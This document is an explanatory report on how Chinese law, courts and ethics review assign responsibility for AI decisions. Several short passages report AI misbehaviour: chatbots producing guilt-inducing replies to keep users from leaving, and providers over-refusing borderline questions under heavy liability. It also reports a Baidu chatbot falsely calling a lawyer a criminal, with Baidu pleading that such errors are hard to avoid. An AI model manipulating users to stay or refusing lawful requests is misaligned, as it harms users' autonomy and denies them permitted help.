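# Who answers for what AI decides: how Chinese regulators, courts, scholars and the public frame AI moral decision-making and accountability

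## Who speaks about AI responsibility in China, and in what terms

AI accountability is the question of who must answer for a harmful decision made by a computer system rather than a person. In China, those trying to settle this question include Communist Party leaders, ministry officials, judges, philosophers, company executives and many social media users. Some can fine a company or order it to pay, while others can only argue. They also mean different things by "responsibility", so people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different questions.

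China has no single law on artificial intelligence (AI). Its AI rules appear in general statutes such as the Civil Code, ministry measures on particular technologies, court documents and many ethical guidelines.

### Three questions about one chatbot

A court ordered an apology after an AI answer feature run by Baidu, the Chinese search company, falsely described a lawyer as a convicted criminal, according to the OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. 第一帮帮团's *AI凭空编造获刑信息，平台竟回应AI幻觉难以避免？* (2026) reports that Baidu responded to the complaint by saying that hallucinations, the engineers' term for information an AI system makes up, are hard to avoid.

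Whether the chatbot made a moral decision depends on whether it is a moral agent, meaning a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can properly praise or blame for what it does. A healthy adult is a moral agent, unlike a roof tile that falls on a passer-by. The chatbot seems closer to the tile, since it put together a plausible sentence without any ill will toward the lawyer. But a chatbot can also produce pages of moral reasoning on request, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters.

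Blame is a separate question. The engineers at the developer (the organisation that builds the system) did not intend that sentence and could not have predicted it. Nobody at the provider (the organisation that offers the system as a service) read it before it went out. The user only typed a name. If none of these people had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed, there is a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Whether such gaps exist is open to dispute, because if hallucinations are hard to avoid, as Baidu argued in its defence, the company presumably knew that before it launched the product.

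Another question is who must pay or be punished. Under fault liability, a person pays for harm only if they acted wrongly or carelessly, so the lawyer would have to show, for example, that the provider ignored a complaint. Under strict liability (无过错责任), the provider would pay even if it had taken every reasonable care. Chinese courts have so far applied fault liability in such cases. *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (MLex, 2026) reports that the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court held a provider liable for false AI output about a real person but did not apply strict liability. Punishment is a separate matter, because a regulator can fine a company even when no victim has sued.

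People can consistently believe that the chatbot is not a moral agent and that no individual deserves blame, and still want the company to pay. Insurers pay for car crashes without anyone thinking they did wrong. Chinese law blurs the line between liability and blame in one place, though, because the Civil Code lists an apology among its civil remedies. A judge can therefore order a company to apologize, which people ordinarily do when they accept blame.

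The Chinese word 责任 covers duty, moral responsibility and legal liability, so translators have to choose. In July 2026 the newspaper Legal Daily interviewed two legal scholars about AI legislation, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University. Zhi uses 责任 in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). China Daily's English excerpts, *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), translate it as "responsibilities" in one place and "legal liability" in another, both acceptable. The same word appears in primary responsibility (主体责任), the regulators' principle that the organisation running a service must itself prevent and answer for the harm it does, where it means something closer to a duty than to guilt.

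### The speakers and their authority

The Party leadership has the final say, and the legislature acknowledges this in writing. The National People's Congress (NPC) is China's parliament, and its Standing Committee passes most laws between the yearly sessions. In its annual lawmaking plan, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), the Standing Committee undertakes to report major legislative questions to the Party centre and ask for instructions.

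Below that level, the most important body for companies is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which is also the office of a Party commission. It wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms and led the drafting of those on generative AI. It also polices what people post online.

The science and industry ministries deal more with ethics. The Ministry of Science and Technology issued a set of Governance Principles in 2019, which the Berlin research institute MERICS described in 2021 as the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to then. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has since taken a visible part, helping to guide an action plan on AI ethics that came out at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua.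 The market regulator handles technical standards, and its officials count 78 international AI standards that China has led, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

The Supreme People's Court heads the court system and tells lower judges how to interpret the law. On 7 September 2026 it issued an opinion on AI disputes that deals with hallucinated content, among other things (Xinhua, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*, 2026).

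Scholars have no formal power but have considerable access to government. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* lists Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as members of the science ministry's AI governance committee. Executives from the retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition firm Megvii also sat on it. These companies therefore help write the principles, and the government is often also their customer. MERICS thought the companies' own ethics codes were sincere but that most contained few concrete measures. Megvii announced an ethics committee, but one of the international members it listed said he had never joined.

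Ordinary users speak mainly through WeChat (a messaging and publishing app), Weibo (a microblog) and Zhihu (a question-and-answer site). They hold no office but have some influence. When Baidu's chief executive Robin Li said in 2018 that Chinese people were willing to trade privacy for convenience, many users protested online. The next year a visitor to a Hangzhou wildlife park sued over its face-scanning gates, and won. MERICS credits this kind of consumer anger with pushing regulators towards stricter data rules.

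### What public debate can and cannot show

The party-state sets limits on all this discussion, and they are much tighter for criticism of the state than for criticism of a company. Criticising a company still carries some risk. In August 2026 the police publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses. In one, they said, a man in Yangzhou had invented a story that a self-driving vehicle hit a sanitation worker. Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). The story may well have been false, but someone who sees a real robotaxi accident and isn't sure of the details now has a reason to keep quiet.

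A critical Weibo post that stays up is decent evidence that some people hold the view and that censors either tolerate it or missed it. It reveals very little about how many people hold it, because deletion and self-censorship both skew the sample. Silence is even weaker evidence. If hardly anyone on Zhihu asks who answers for a police algorithm, users may be content or they may be careful, and one can't tell which from the posts alone. Surveys avoid some of these problems, although people can be careful with pollsters too. In a 2019 survey that MERICS cites, over 70 percent of respondents worried about privacy as facial recognition spread.

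Articles in state media such as Xinhua or Legal Daily are good evidence of what officials are happy to see in print, but poor evidence of what the public thinks. The emphasis can also vary with the intended audience. Legal Daily ran its interview under a headline about putting innovation and development first, while the English excerpts in China Daily ran under a headline about the need for effective legislation. Both themes are in the interview, but a foreigner who read only the English headline would think the scholars' main worry was a lack of control.

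### How far each kind of rule binds

A good many misunderstandings about Chinese AI policy come from treating every official document as a "law". They differ a lot in force.

| Kind of rule | Who issues it | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | The NPC or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone; courts apply it directly |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | The State Council, China's cabinet | Binds everyone, but must agree with the laws |
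| Local regulation (地方性法规) | Provincial and city congresses | Binds within the province or city |
| Departmental measures (部门规章) | Ministries and the Cyberspace Administration | Bind those they cover, with limited penalties |
| Judicial interpretation or opinion | The Supreme People's Court | An interpretation binds courts; an opinion steers them |
| Standard (标准) | The market regulator and standards bodies | Compulsory if marked mandatory, otherwise voluntary |
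| Ethical guideline | Ministries, expert committees, companies | No legal force of its own |

Most AI-specific rules are departmental measures, which rank fairly low in the legal hierarchy. A ministry cannot use them to create new duties for citizens or companies without some basis in a higher rule, and the only penalties it can set in them on its own authority are warnings, public criticism and capped fines. Zhi therefore wants to move the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment to a higher rank, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce.

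Chinese court decisions are less binding than a reader from a common-law country would expect. The Beijing Internet Court published eight "typical cases" on AI in September 2025. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing* explains that such cases guide lower courts and the public but are not binding precedents. A ruling against one chatbot provider should therefore carry weight with later judges, but they don't have to follow it.

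The weaker documents can still affect companies indirectly. A voluntary standard becomes hard to ignore once a regulator uses it to decide whether a product may launch, and a judge deciding whether a company was careless may look at what industry guidelines recommend.

### The missing AI law

NPC delegates have repeatedly proposed an AI law. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* lists it among the closely watched ideas on which NPC committees had nothing meaningful to report for 2025.

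Officials' promises of AI legislation grew stronger during 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, spoke of speeding up research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). In May the State Council put faster "comprehensive" AI legislation on its agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). By November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, was promising to accelerate a "basic, comprehensive" law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the promise and added that China still had no unified national statute on AI.

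The formal status of a comprehensive AI law hardly changed. The NPC Standing Committee sorts its 2026 bills into 15 that it is continuing to review, 19 due for a first reading, and a looser group of preparatory projects. AI is in the last group, in the same clause as farm support and online abuse. The instruction is to proceed with research and drafting and to schedule a review if circumstances allow. At its session that ended on 6 November, the committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, among others, but none on AI. It did ratify an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Since a Chinese bill normally needs three readings, a comprehensive AI law is unlikely before well into 2027 and could take much longer.

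Part of the delay is deliberate. Zhi defends passing narrow rules first and a general law later, once lawmakers understand how the technology develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules are working. In the meantime, cities and provinces serve as testing grounds, a role that *AI立法地方探路* (2026), from the state news magazine Liaowang, describes as scouting the path. Zhi lists the division of responsibility among developers, providers and users as one of the gaps that legislators have yet to fill, so waiting also leaves part of the question of accountability unsettled.

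Self-driving cars may be the first to get statutory rules. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the Standing Committee in August 2026, includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles, as Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) notes. Agencies also keep adding narrower rules. The latest is a National Data Administration draft on data rules for AI, which 高 (2026) reported in late November in *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展*.

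The main instruments, by date of issue:

- May 2019: Beijing AI Principles (ethical guideline)
- June 2019: Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI (ethical guideline)
- May 2020: Civil Code (law)
- August 2021: Personal Information Protection Law (law)
- September 2021: Ethical Norms for a New Generation of AI (ethical guideline)
- December 2021: Provisions on Algorithmic Recommendation (departmental measures)
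- March 2022: Opinions on Strengthening the Ethical Governance of Science and Technology (Party and State Council policy)
- November 2022: Provisions on Deep Synthesis (departmental measures)
- December 2022: Opinions on the Use of AI in the Courts (judicial opinion)
- July 2023: Interim Measures for Generative AI Services (departmental measures)
- September 2023: Trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (ministerial document)
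- October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative (diplomatic proposal)
- September 2024: AI Safety Governance Framework (guideline from a standards committee)
- March 2025: Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Content (ministerial document)
- October 2025: amended Cybersecurity Law (law)
- July 2026: Action Plan on International AI Ethics Governance (ethical guideline)
- August 2026: draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law (bill)
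- September 2026: Supreme People's Court opinion on AI disputes (judicial opinion)
- November 2026: draft opinions on data rules for AI (open for public comment)

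## The regulators' view: the company that runs the system answers for it

Since 2022, without waiting for a general AI law, the Cyberspace Administration and its partner ministries have put most of the burden of accountability on the provider, under the principle of primary responsibility. That principle includes a duty to prevent harm, so a company can break the rules before anyone gets hurt.

### Why the provider

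Regulators rarely set out the argument in one place, but it is easy to piece together from the rules. A company builds or buys an algorithm, usually to keep people watching or shopping, and earns the revenue. It can test the results and, if they are bad, retrain the system or switch it off. Users can do none of this, and often can't tell that an algorithm affected the outcome.

On this view, a company can't excuse itself by saying its system is opaque. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary on the first algorithm rules, lists "black boxes" (systems whose workings outsiders cannot see) alongside discrimination among the problems that worry people worldwide. Under Article 19 of the later rules on generative AI, a provider must explain its training data and algorithm to inspectors who ask, so a company that can't explain its own model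 has a legal problem even if the model has harmed no one.

Some in the industry have accepted the premise. China Electronics News (2022) quotes Su Hua, co-founder of the short-video company Kuaishou, as saying that algorithms have values because there are people behind them, and that a defect in an algorithm is a defect in those values.

On this view, Baidu's plea that hallucinations are hard to avoid does little to excuse a provider, because the provider can measure its model's error rate before launch. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Beijing law firm's newsletter, says in its summary of the newest rules that providers may not use "autonomous machine behaviour" to dilute their liability for defects, data leaks or algorithmic errors. No article of those rules contains that sentence, but it is a fair account of how they work.

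### The duties, rule by rule

The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Article 2 covers video feeds, search rankings and dispatch systems such as those that assign orders to couriers. Article 7 gives providers "primary responsibility for algorithmic security", as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Providers must check the algorithm, run an ethics review, protect data, handle incidents and employ enough specialists to do this work.

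A provider must tell users that it uses an algorithm and roughly how it works (Article 16). It must let them turn off personalised recommendations, or delete the tags the system has attached to them (Article 17). It must offer older people services that suit their needs and some protection from online fraud (Article 19). Platforms that dispatch workers must protect their pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set hours (Article 20). Sellers may not use a customer's habits to impose unreasonably different prices (Article 21). Public anger at delivery platforms and online sellers prompted the labour and price rules.

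The penalties are uneven. Under Article 31, a company that fails to file its algorithm or offers no off switch, and then refuses to fix the problem, risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000). For breaches of the articles on older people, workers and prices, Article 32 only refers officials to other laws, so a courier with a grievance about the algorithm needs some other law to cover it. Article 32 treats the duty to spread "mainstream" values the same way, so this approach isn't limited to protections for users. Graham Webster of DigiChina also noticed that the final text dropped the draft's ban on discriminatory user tags.

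The deep synthesis provisions of January 2023 made providers answer for much more of what their users do. Deep synthesis is software that fabricates or alters faces, voices, text and scenes. Under Articles 9 and 10, as translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), the provider must verify each user's real identity and review both what the user enters and what the software produces. If someone uses the tool to spread a false story, the provider must act to dispel it and report it (Article 11). Developers, whom the provisions call "technical supporters", share the duties to manage training data, check the algorithms and file them (Articles 14, 15 and 19).

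The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since August of that year, go further. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a "producer" of online content. A social network can often argue that someone else wrote an offending post and that it removed the post once it knew, but a chatbot company has no other author to point to, and officials treat the output as its own. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report to the authorities (Article 14). It must also take steps against discrimination at every stage from design to service (Article 4). A court can still decline to apply strict liability when someone sues, as the Nanjing appeal court did.

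The labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, make it easier to trace content back to a company. Under Article 4 of AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), providers must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated material that could mislead people. They must also put a hidden label in the file's data, with the provider's name or code and a reference number (Article 5). Platforms check uploads for the hidden label and mark a file as AI-generated if they find one, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected if they detect only traces of AI generation (Article 6). A provider may supply a copy with no visible label if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps logs for at least six months (Article 9).

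The newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI companions, services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional exchange with the user. They don't cover customer-service bots or work assistants. Providers now answer for the relationship with the user, which is a vaguer responsibility than answering for bad content. In the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 8 bars providers from pandering to users until they become emotionally dependent, or manipulating them into unreasonable decisions that harm them. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace human contact, and Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors.

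Providers must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use (Article 18) and let them leave without prolonging the conversation (Article 19). In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan mentions foreign research in which chatbots produced guilt-inducing replies when users tried to end a chat.

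### Article 24 and the right to an explanation

All of these rules rank below a statute. Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) is the closest thing China has to a general statutory rule on automated decision-making (using a computer program to assess people and decide something about them).

Anyone who uses personal data for automated decisions must make the process transparent and the results fair, and may not treat people unreasonably differently on price or other terms. The word "unreasonably" presumably allows a student discount, but not charging a regular customer more for the same hotel room because software has inferred that she never compares prices.

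Marketing based on automated decisions must come with a version that ignores the person's characteristics, or with an easy way to refuse it.

The remaining part of Article 24 concerns decisions that may significantly affect someone's rights and interests. If a bank's software turns down a loan, the applicant may ask the bank to explain, and may refuse a decision that the bank made only by automated means. Refusing doesn't get her the loan. Presumably a human then has to review the case, but the article sets no standard for how careful that review must be, or for how much a clerk must do before a decision stops being "only" automated.

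Under Article 21, the bank must supervise any contractor that processes data on its behalf, so it can't simply blame its software supplier. If two companies decide together how to use the data and one causes damage, each is liable for all of it (Article 20).

The Chinese lawyers Niu Binbin and Chen Yongbo (2024), in *自动化决策权利对抗体系的完善*, criticise vague concepts and missing procedures for enforcing the rights. Chen works at a Shanghai court, so the complaint about procedure deserves some weight. Niu and Chen would limit "significant" effects to real harm to a person's legal position, but they also read the fairness requirement as a duty on the company to analyse its data processing reasonably. If courts adopted this reading, a company could not defend an unfair result by saying it had never analysed the processing.

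### One company, from filing to fine

A start-up in Shanghai that wants to offer an AI companion to lonely adults must assess the service's safety and send a report to the city's cyberspace office before launch. The report must cover, among other things, the training data, how the company handles complaints and how it spots users in crisis.

The company must also file its algorithm within ten working days of launch, under the 2022 provisions. If the paperwork is complete, the regulator then has 30 working days to issue a filing number. A companion app has reason to file sooner, because app stores must check its assessment and filing when they review it for listing. Foreign companies file too. According to Merits & Tree, Apple's AI features were among seven on-phone services whose completed filings the regulator announced in July 2026.

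Once the app launches, users register and give their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide, the company must step in and alert that contact promptly. The app needs a new safety assessment when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) highlights these thresholds for the firm's clients.

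Suppose a user complains that an AI companion keeps urging her to drop her friends. The company that runs it must have a complaints channel with published deadlines, and she can also go straight to the regulator. If officials see a serious risk, they can summon the company's legal representative and demand changes. They can also issue a warning and have the company suspend new registrations. If the company refuses to comply, or the case is serious, they can shut down the service and add a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the breach endangered someone's life or health and caused actual harm. Fines go to the state, so the user would have to sue to get compensation.

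These fines are tiny for a large company. Zhipu, one of China's best-known chatbot developers, set out in July 2026 to raise about HK$31 billion by selling new shares, and the top fine is less than a thousandth of one percent of that. Ministries can't set fines much higher on their own authority. The Personal Information Protection Law allows up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover for grave breaches, but only for misuse of personal data. Most companies have more to fear from losing their service or its place in the app store.

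Zhipu has been through a milder version of this. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre named 35 apps, including Zhipu's chatbot and its rival Kimi, that had collected personal data without proper authorisation or need, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). This doesn't seem to have deterred investors.

### What the enforcement figures measure

Filing has become routine. Beijing had more than 200 registered models by January 2026, about 30 percent of the country's total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). This implies roughly 700 nationwide.

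The regulator also runs campaigns, the largest of which began in April 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes a four-month effort against disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of classic literature and what officials called "digital swill" (muddled or low-grade AI content). The first phase focused on unregistered models, weak filters, missing labels and data poisoning (planting bad material in data that AI systems use). On 6 July the regulator announced that this phase had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products. Merits & Tree's newsletter, which carries a notice that AI tools helped write it, reports this figure, and MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) takes the same figure from the official statement.

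Other official tallies appear in MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*, TechNode (2025) and TechNode (2026), and in two machine-written OECD database entries, *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) and *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026).

| Tally | AI products | Posts or items | Accounts | Source |
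|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, April to June 2025 | about 2,700 agents | over 820,000 | over 1,400 | TechNode |
| National campaign, first phase, 2025 | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | nearly 3,700 | MLex |
| Unlabelled AI content, February 2026 | not given | over 543,000 | 13,421 | TechNode |
| Unlabelled AI content, May 2026 | not given | not given | over 98,000 | OECD |
| National campaign, first phase, April to July 2026 | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 | MLex |
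| National campaign, September 2026 | 2,400 apps | over 5.6 million | 49,000 | OECD |

These numbers are hard to reconcile. Shanghai seems to account for most of the 2025 national total, so either the city did most of the work or officials counted differently in different places. The September 2026 row presumably covers the campaign's second phase, since its count of posts is lower than July's. The figure of 14,000 products is not a count of companies, because it includes "agents", which an ordinary user can set up in a few minutes on some platforms.

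The campaigns led companies to do the policing themselves, which is how primary responsibility is meant to work. Merits & Tree reports that Huawei added a check on filing and labelling to its app store, and that DeepSeek built a detector for abnormal data into its data collection.

But nearly all the figures in the table are counts of what officials or platforms removed or penalised. These counts don't show how many people asked for an explanation under Article 24 or how many couriers got a fairer algorithm, and they could be high even if those rights went unused.

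### Whose interests the duties serve

The same articles protect users and enforce political censorship. The first item on the companion rules' list of banned content includes inciting subversion and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. The next item is encouraging suicide. A company will probably use the same filters and staff to block both. Article 4 of the generative AI measures likewise puts "core socialist values" next to the rule against discrimination.

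Article 14 of the 2022 provisions bars platforms from manipulating trending lists to influence public opinion, yet Article 11 requires them to fill those lists with content that fits mainstream values. The regulators evidently accept the steering of public opinion but object to companies doing it for their own ends.

A Cyberspace Administration official cited by Legal Affairs Reference openly listed national security and the public interest among the aims of the companion rules, along with citizens' rights. DigiChina's translators summed up an earlier policy from nine agencies, the *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), as stressing both business responsibility and party-state priorities. The regulators' case is strong on who can prevent harm but less convincing on whom the company should answer to, because the officials who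 protect users from manipulative chatbots also decide what those chatbots may tell them about history.

Heavy duties may also make companies censor more than the law requires. Because the categories of illegal output are so loose, a provider that answers for it has good reason to refuse borderline questions. The measures penalize providers for letting too much through but not for blocking too much. Companion apps face a similar problem with users in distress. A company that alerts a family member over a dark joke loses little, but the user may lose a good deal. Xin calls the balance between protecting users and respecting their autonomy a key question that regulators will have to keep working on. It is hard to say how much over-blocking happens, because the official tallies don't count lawful posts that companies removed by mistake.

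The regulators can reply that they have held back where they could. Article 3 of the generative AI measures provides for "inclusive, prudent" supervision, and the measures exempt organisations that don't offer their systems to the mainland public. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the final text also dropped the draft's requirement to make users register their real identities. That concession is smaller than it looks, because the deep synthesis provisions, which also cover chatbots, still require identity checks. Excluding work assistants and customer-service bots from the companion rules probably helps companies more.

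Xin offers a different defence in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), which is based on a draft of the companion rules. She argues that the Chinese approach takes users' vulnerability seriously, whereas American laws leave most choices to the user and step in only for extreme cases such as self-harm. Users' vulnerability is a good reason to put duties on providers, but it doesn't explain the need for a ban on historical nihilism.

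Other Chinese critics mostly accept the principle but criticize how the rules are drafted. Liu Tianlong's *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025) finds that lawyers still dispute what kind of legal act a filing is, and that the public learns too little from it. The dispute matters in practice because, under the 2022 provisions, officials issue a filing number once the paperwork is complete, so the number on an app doesn't show that anyone has vouched for its algorithm.

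Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object that the companion rules don't make clear whom they regulate, and want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Many companion apps run on another company's model. Under Article 22 of the generative AI measures, a company that sells access to its model through a programming interface is a provider too. If a companion persuades a user to harm himself, both companies may have primary responsibility, and neither the companion rules nor the generative AI measures contain a rule for dividing it between them.

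## The ethics-review view: a committee settles the moral questions before release

Primary responsibility makes a company answerable for its system but gives little guidance on hard moral choices, such as how many false alarms a hospital should accept to catch one more emergency. China's science and industry ministries want people to make those choices before anyone uses the system. They use ethics review, in which a committee examines a research or development project and can approve it, require changes or refuse it.

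The argument for settling moral questions before release is fairly strong. A committee has weeks to deliberate and its members can be asked to explain themselves later, whereas a model in use answers in a fraction of a second and faces no consequences if the answer is bad. Developers also make many of the moral choices behind an automated decision beforehand, whether or not they see them as moral, when they choose the training data or set the score that triggers an alarm.

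### From principles to procedure

In 2019 the ethics policy was little more than a list of good intentions. A national expert committee published eight principles, including harmony, shared responsibility, and safety and controllability (CGTN, *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, 2019). Controllability (可控) requires that humans be able to supervise, intervene in and stop an AI system. A weakness of shared responsibility is that each party can blame the others.

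The same committee's Ethical Norms of 2021 were more specific. The text on the science ministry's website has six basic requirements, plus 18 for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Humans must keep the power to decide and bear the final responsibility, though it is still unclear which person is responsible.

Neither document had legal force. In March 2022 the Party leadership and the State Council issued joint opinions on ethics across all of science and technology. The draft had the weightier title of "Guiding Opinions", according to *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

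Article 4 of the general review measures of 2023 requires an organisation working in the life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. According to Mondaq (2023), a legal news site, the committee must have at least seven members, at least five must be present, and decisions need a two-thirds majority of those attending, which means four votes if only five attend.

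### The 2026 measures

The general measures also cover animal experiments and research on human volunteers, so they fit AI only loosely. In spring 2026 ten agencies led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued trial measures written for AI. The official Chinese text is dated 20 March, and the measures took effect on issue, two weeks before the ministry announced them. An English version appears in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

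Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own AI projects. The duty to set up a committee seems to cover only organisations working in sensitive areas, because Article 9 refers back to the 2023 rule, though Geopolitechs' introduction describes it as applying to every AI developer. Organisations with no committee or an inadequate one, and developers with no employer, must send their projects to a service centre, which local governments and ministries can set up.

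A project needs review if it may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The project leader applies for the review, so in practice the person who wants to build the system is the first to judge whether it raises a moral question.

The committee reviews human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. The fairness review covers "algorithmic exploitation", presumably to protect delivery couriers. At least five members must attend a full meeting, and they must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Two members can review a low-risk project, but it goes to a full meeting if they have any doubts or disagree.

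The committee can approve the project, refuse it, or send it back for revision and another review. Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", which sounds more lenient than the Chinese wording.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Committee's decision | 30 days, longer for complex cases |
| Applicant's appeal | 3 working days |
| New decision if the appeal has merit | 7 working days |
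| Opinion of outside experts, where the project needs one | 30 days |
| Follow-up review | Generally every 12 months, or every 6 for projects that need outside experts |
| Emergency review | Generally 72 hours, or 36 hours for the stage before outside experts |

The emergency procedure is for events such as epidemics, when a month's wait could cost lives.

Article 32 sets no penalties of its own and refers officials to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, and to other relevant rules. A company that skips the review and also mishandles patient records could face heavy fines over the records, but it is much less clear what penalty it would face for skipping the review alone.

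### When outside experts must look again

Three kinds of development project need a second review:

- human–machine fusion systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models, apps and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks

In *防风险，AI要有伦理边界* (2026), the state magazine Banyuetan gives the official reasoning that a technology's ethical risks need more care the more autonomous the technology is and the more deeply society depends on it. This reasoning explains the concern with autonomous systems better than the concern with public opinion, where the state is also protecting itself. CSET's translators describe the August 2025 draft as partly a check that technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order".

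The organisation's own committee reviews the project first. The province then assembles a panel of experts to check whether the committee's opinion follows the rules and is reasonable. For centrally owned companies and institutions directly under central bodies, the relevant ministry assembles the panel instead. The committee makes the final decision "based on" the panel's view, but the measures have no rule for cases where the committee disagrees with the panel.

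Under a large exemption in Article 26, a project can skip the outside experts if it already needs filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and if that process covers ethical compliance. The industry ministry officially explains this as a way to lighten the load on companies, and avoiding duplicate reviews is reasonable. But most systems that can sway public opinion probably fall under those rules already, and filing is a poor substitute for review by a panel of experts.

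### What changed from the draft

CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates the August 2025 draft, and the agencies tightened several procedures before issuing the final text. The draft required committees only of organisations with "the necessary prerequisites", which gave companies an easy way to avoid having one. The final version replaces this condition with the 2023 test of whether the research is sensitive. It also gives privacy its own heading and bars a service centre from carrying out both the first and the second review of the same project. For penalties, it names four laws, while the draft named one.

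The final text is weaker on responsibility. The draft called for records good enough to find the stage where something went wrong and determine the "responsible parties". The final version still calls for full records of the data, algorithm, model and system, but no longer mentions identifying who was responsible. This omission matters because the people who keep the records will often be the ones with the most to fear from them.

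The draft also required developers to assess the risks of misuse and abuse, but the final version mentions only the "expected application". A company that clones voices could therefore write its whole assessment about audiobooks and leave out telephone fraud. A good committee would still ask about fraud, but it would have to raise the subject itself.

### A triage model goes through review

A hospital might develop a model that reads chest scans in its emergency department and ranks patients by urgency. The project leader would give the hospital's ethics committee a plan covering the algorithm, data sources, tests and intended patients, along with a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the ethics rules.

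Because the model reads scans, the committee would also consult a guideline on AI imaging research that a national medical ethics subcommittee issued in August 2026. According to Beijing Daily's *我国人工智能医学影像研究迎来首部专项伦理指引* (2026), researchers must in principle get patients' consent, but may go without it for anonymised old scans that have passed ethics review. They must not present synthetic data as data from real patients. The AI's output can't serve directly as the final diagnosis, which the doctor must make.

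The questions below apply the six subjects of Article 15 to this model. The measures call for logs and similar records but leave much of the detail to the hospital, so the last column is a suggestion.

| Subject | What the committee might ask | What the hospital might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Do the sickest patients get treated sooner, and does that justify the risk of a wrong ranking? | Comparison with nurses' own rankings |
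| Fairness | Do the training scans include enough elderly and rural patients? | Make-up of the data, error rates by group |
| Controllability | Can a nurse overrule the ranking, and what happens if the system fails at night? | Log of overrides, fallback plan |
| Transparency | Do staff know what the score means and when to distrust it? | Staff guide, list of known weaknesses |
| Traceable responsibility | Can the hospital reconstruct why a patient waited? | Model version, scan, score, and who acted on it |
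| Privacy | Did patients consent, or are the scans truly anonymous? | Consent forms, or the reasons for a waiver |

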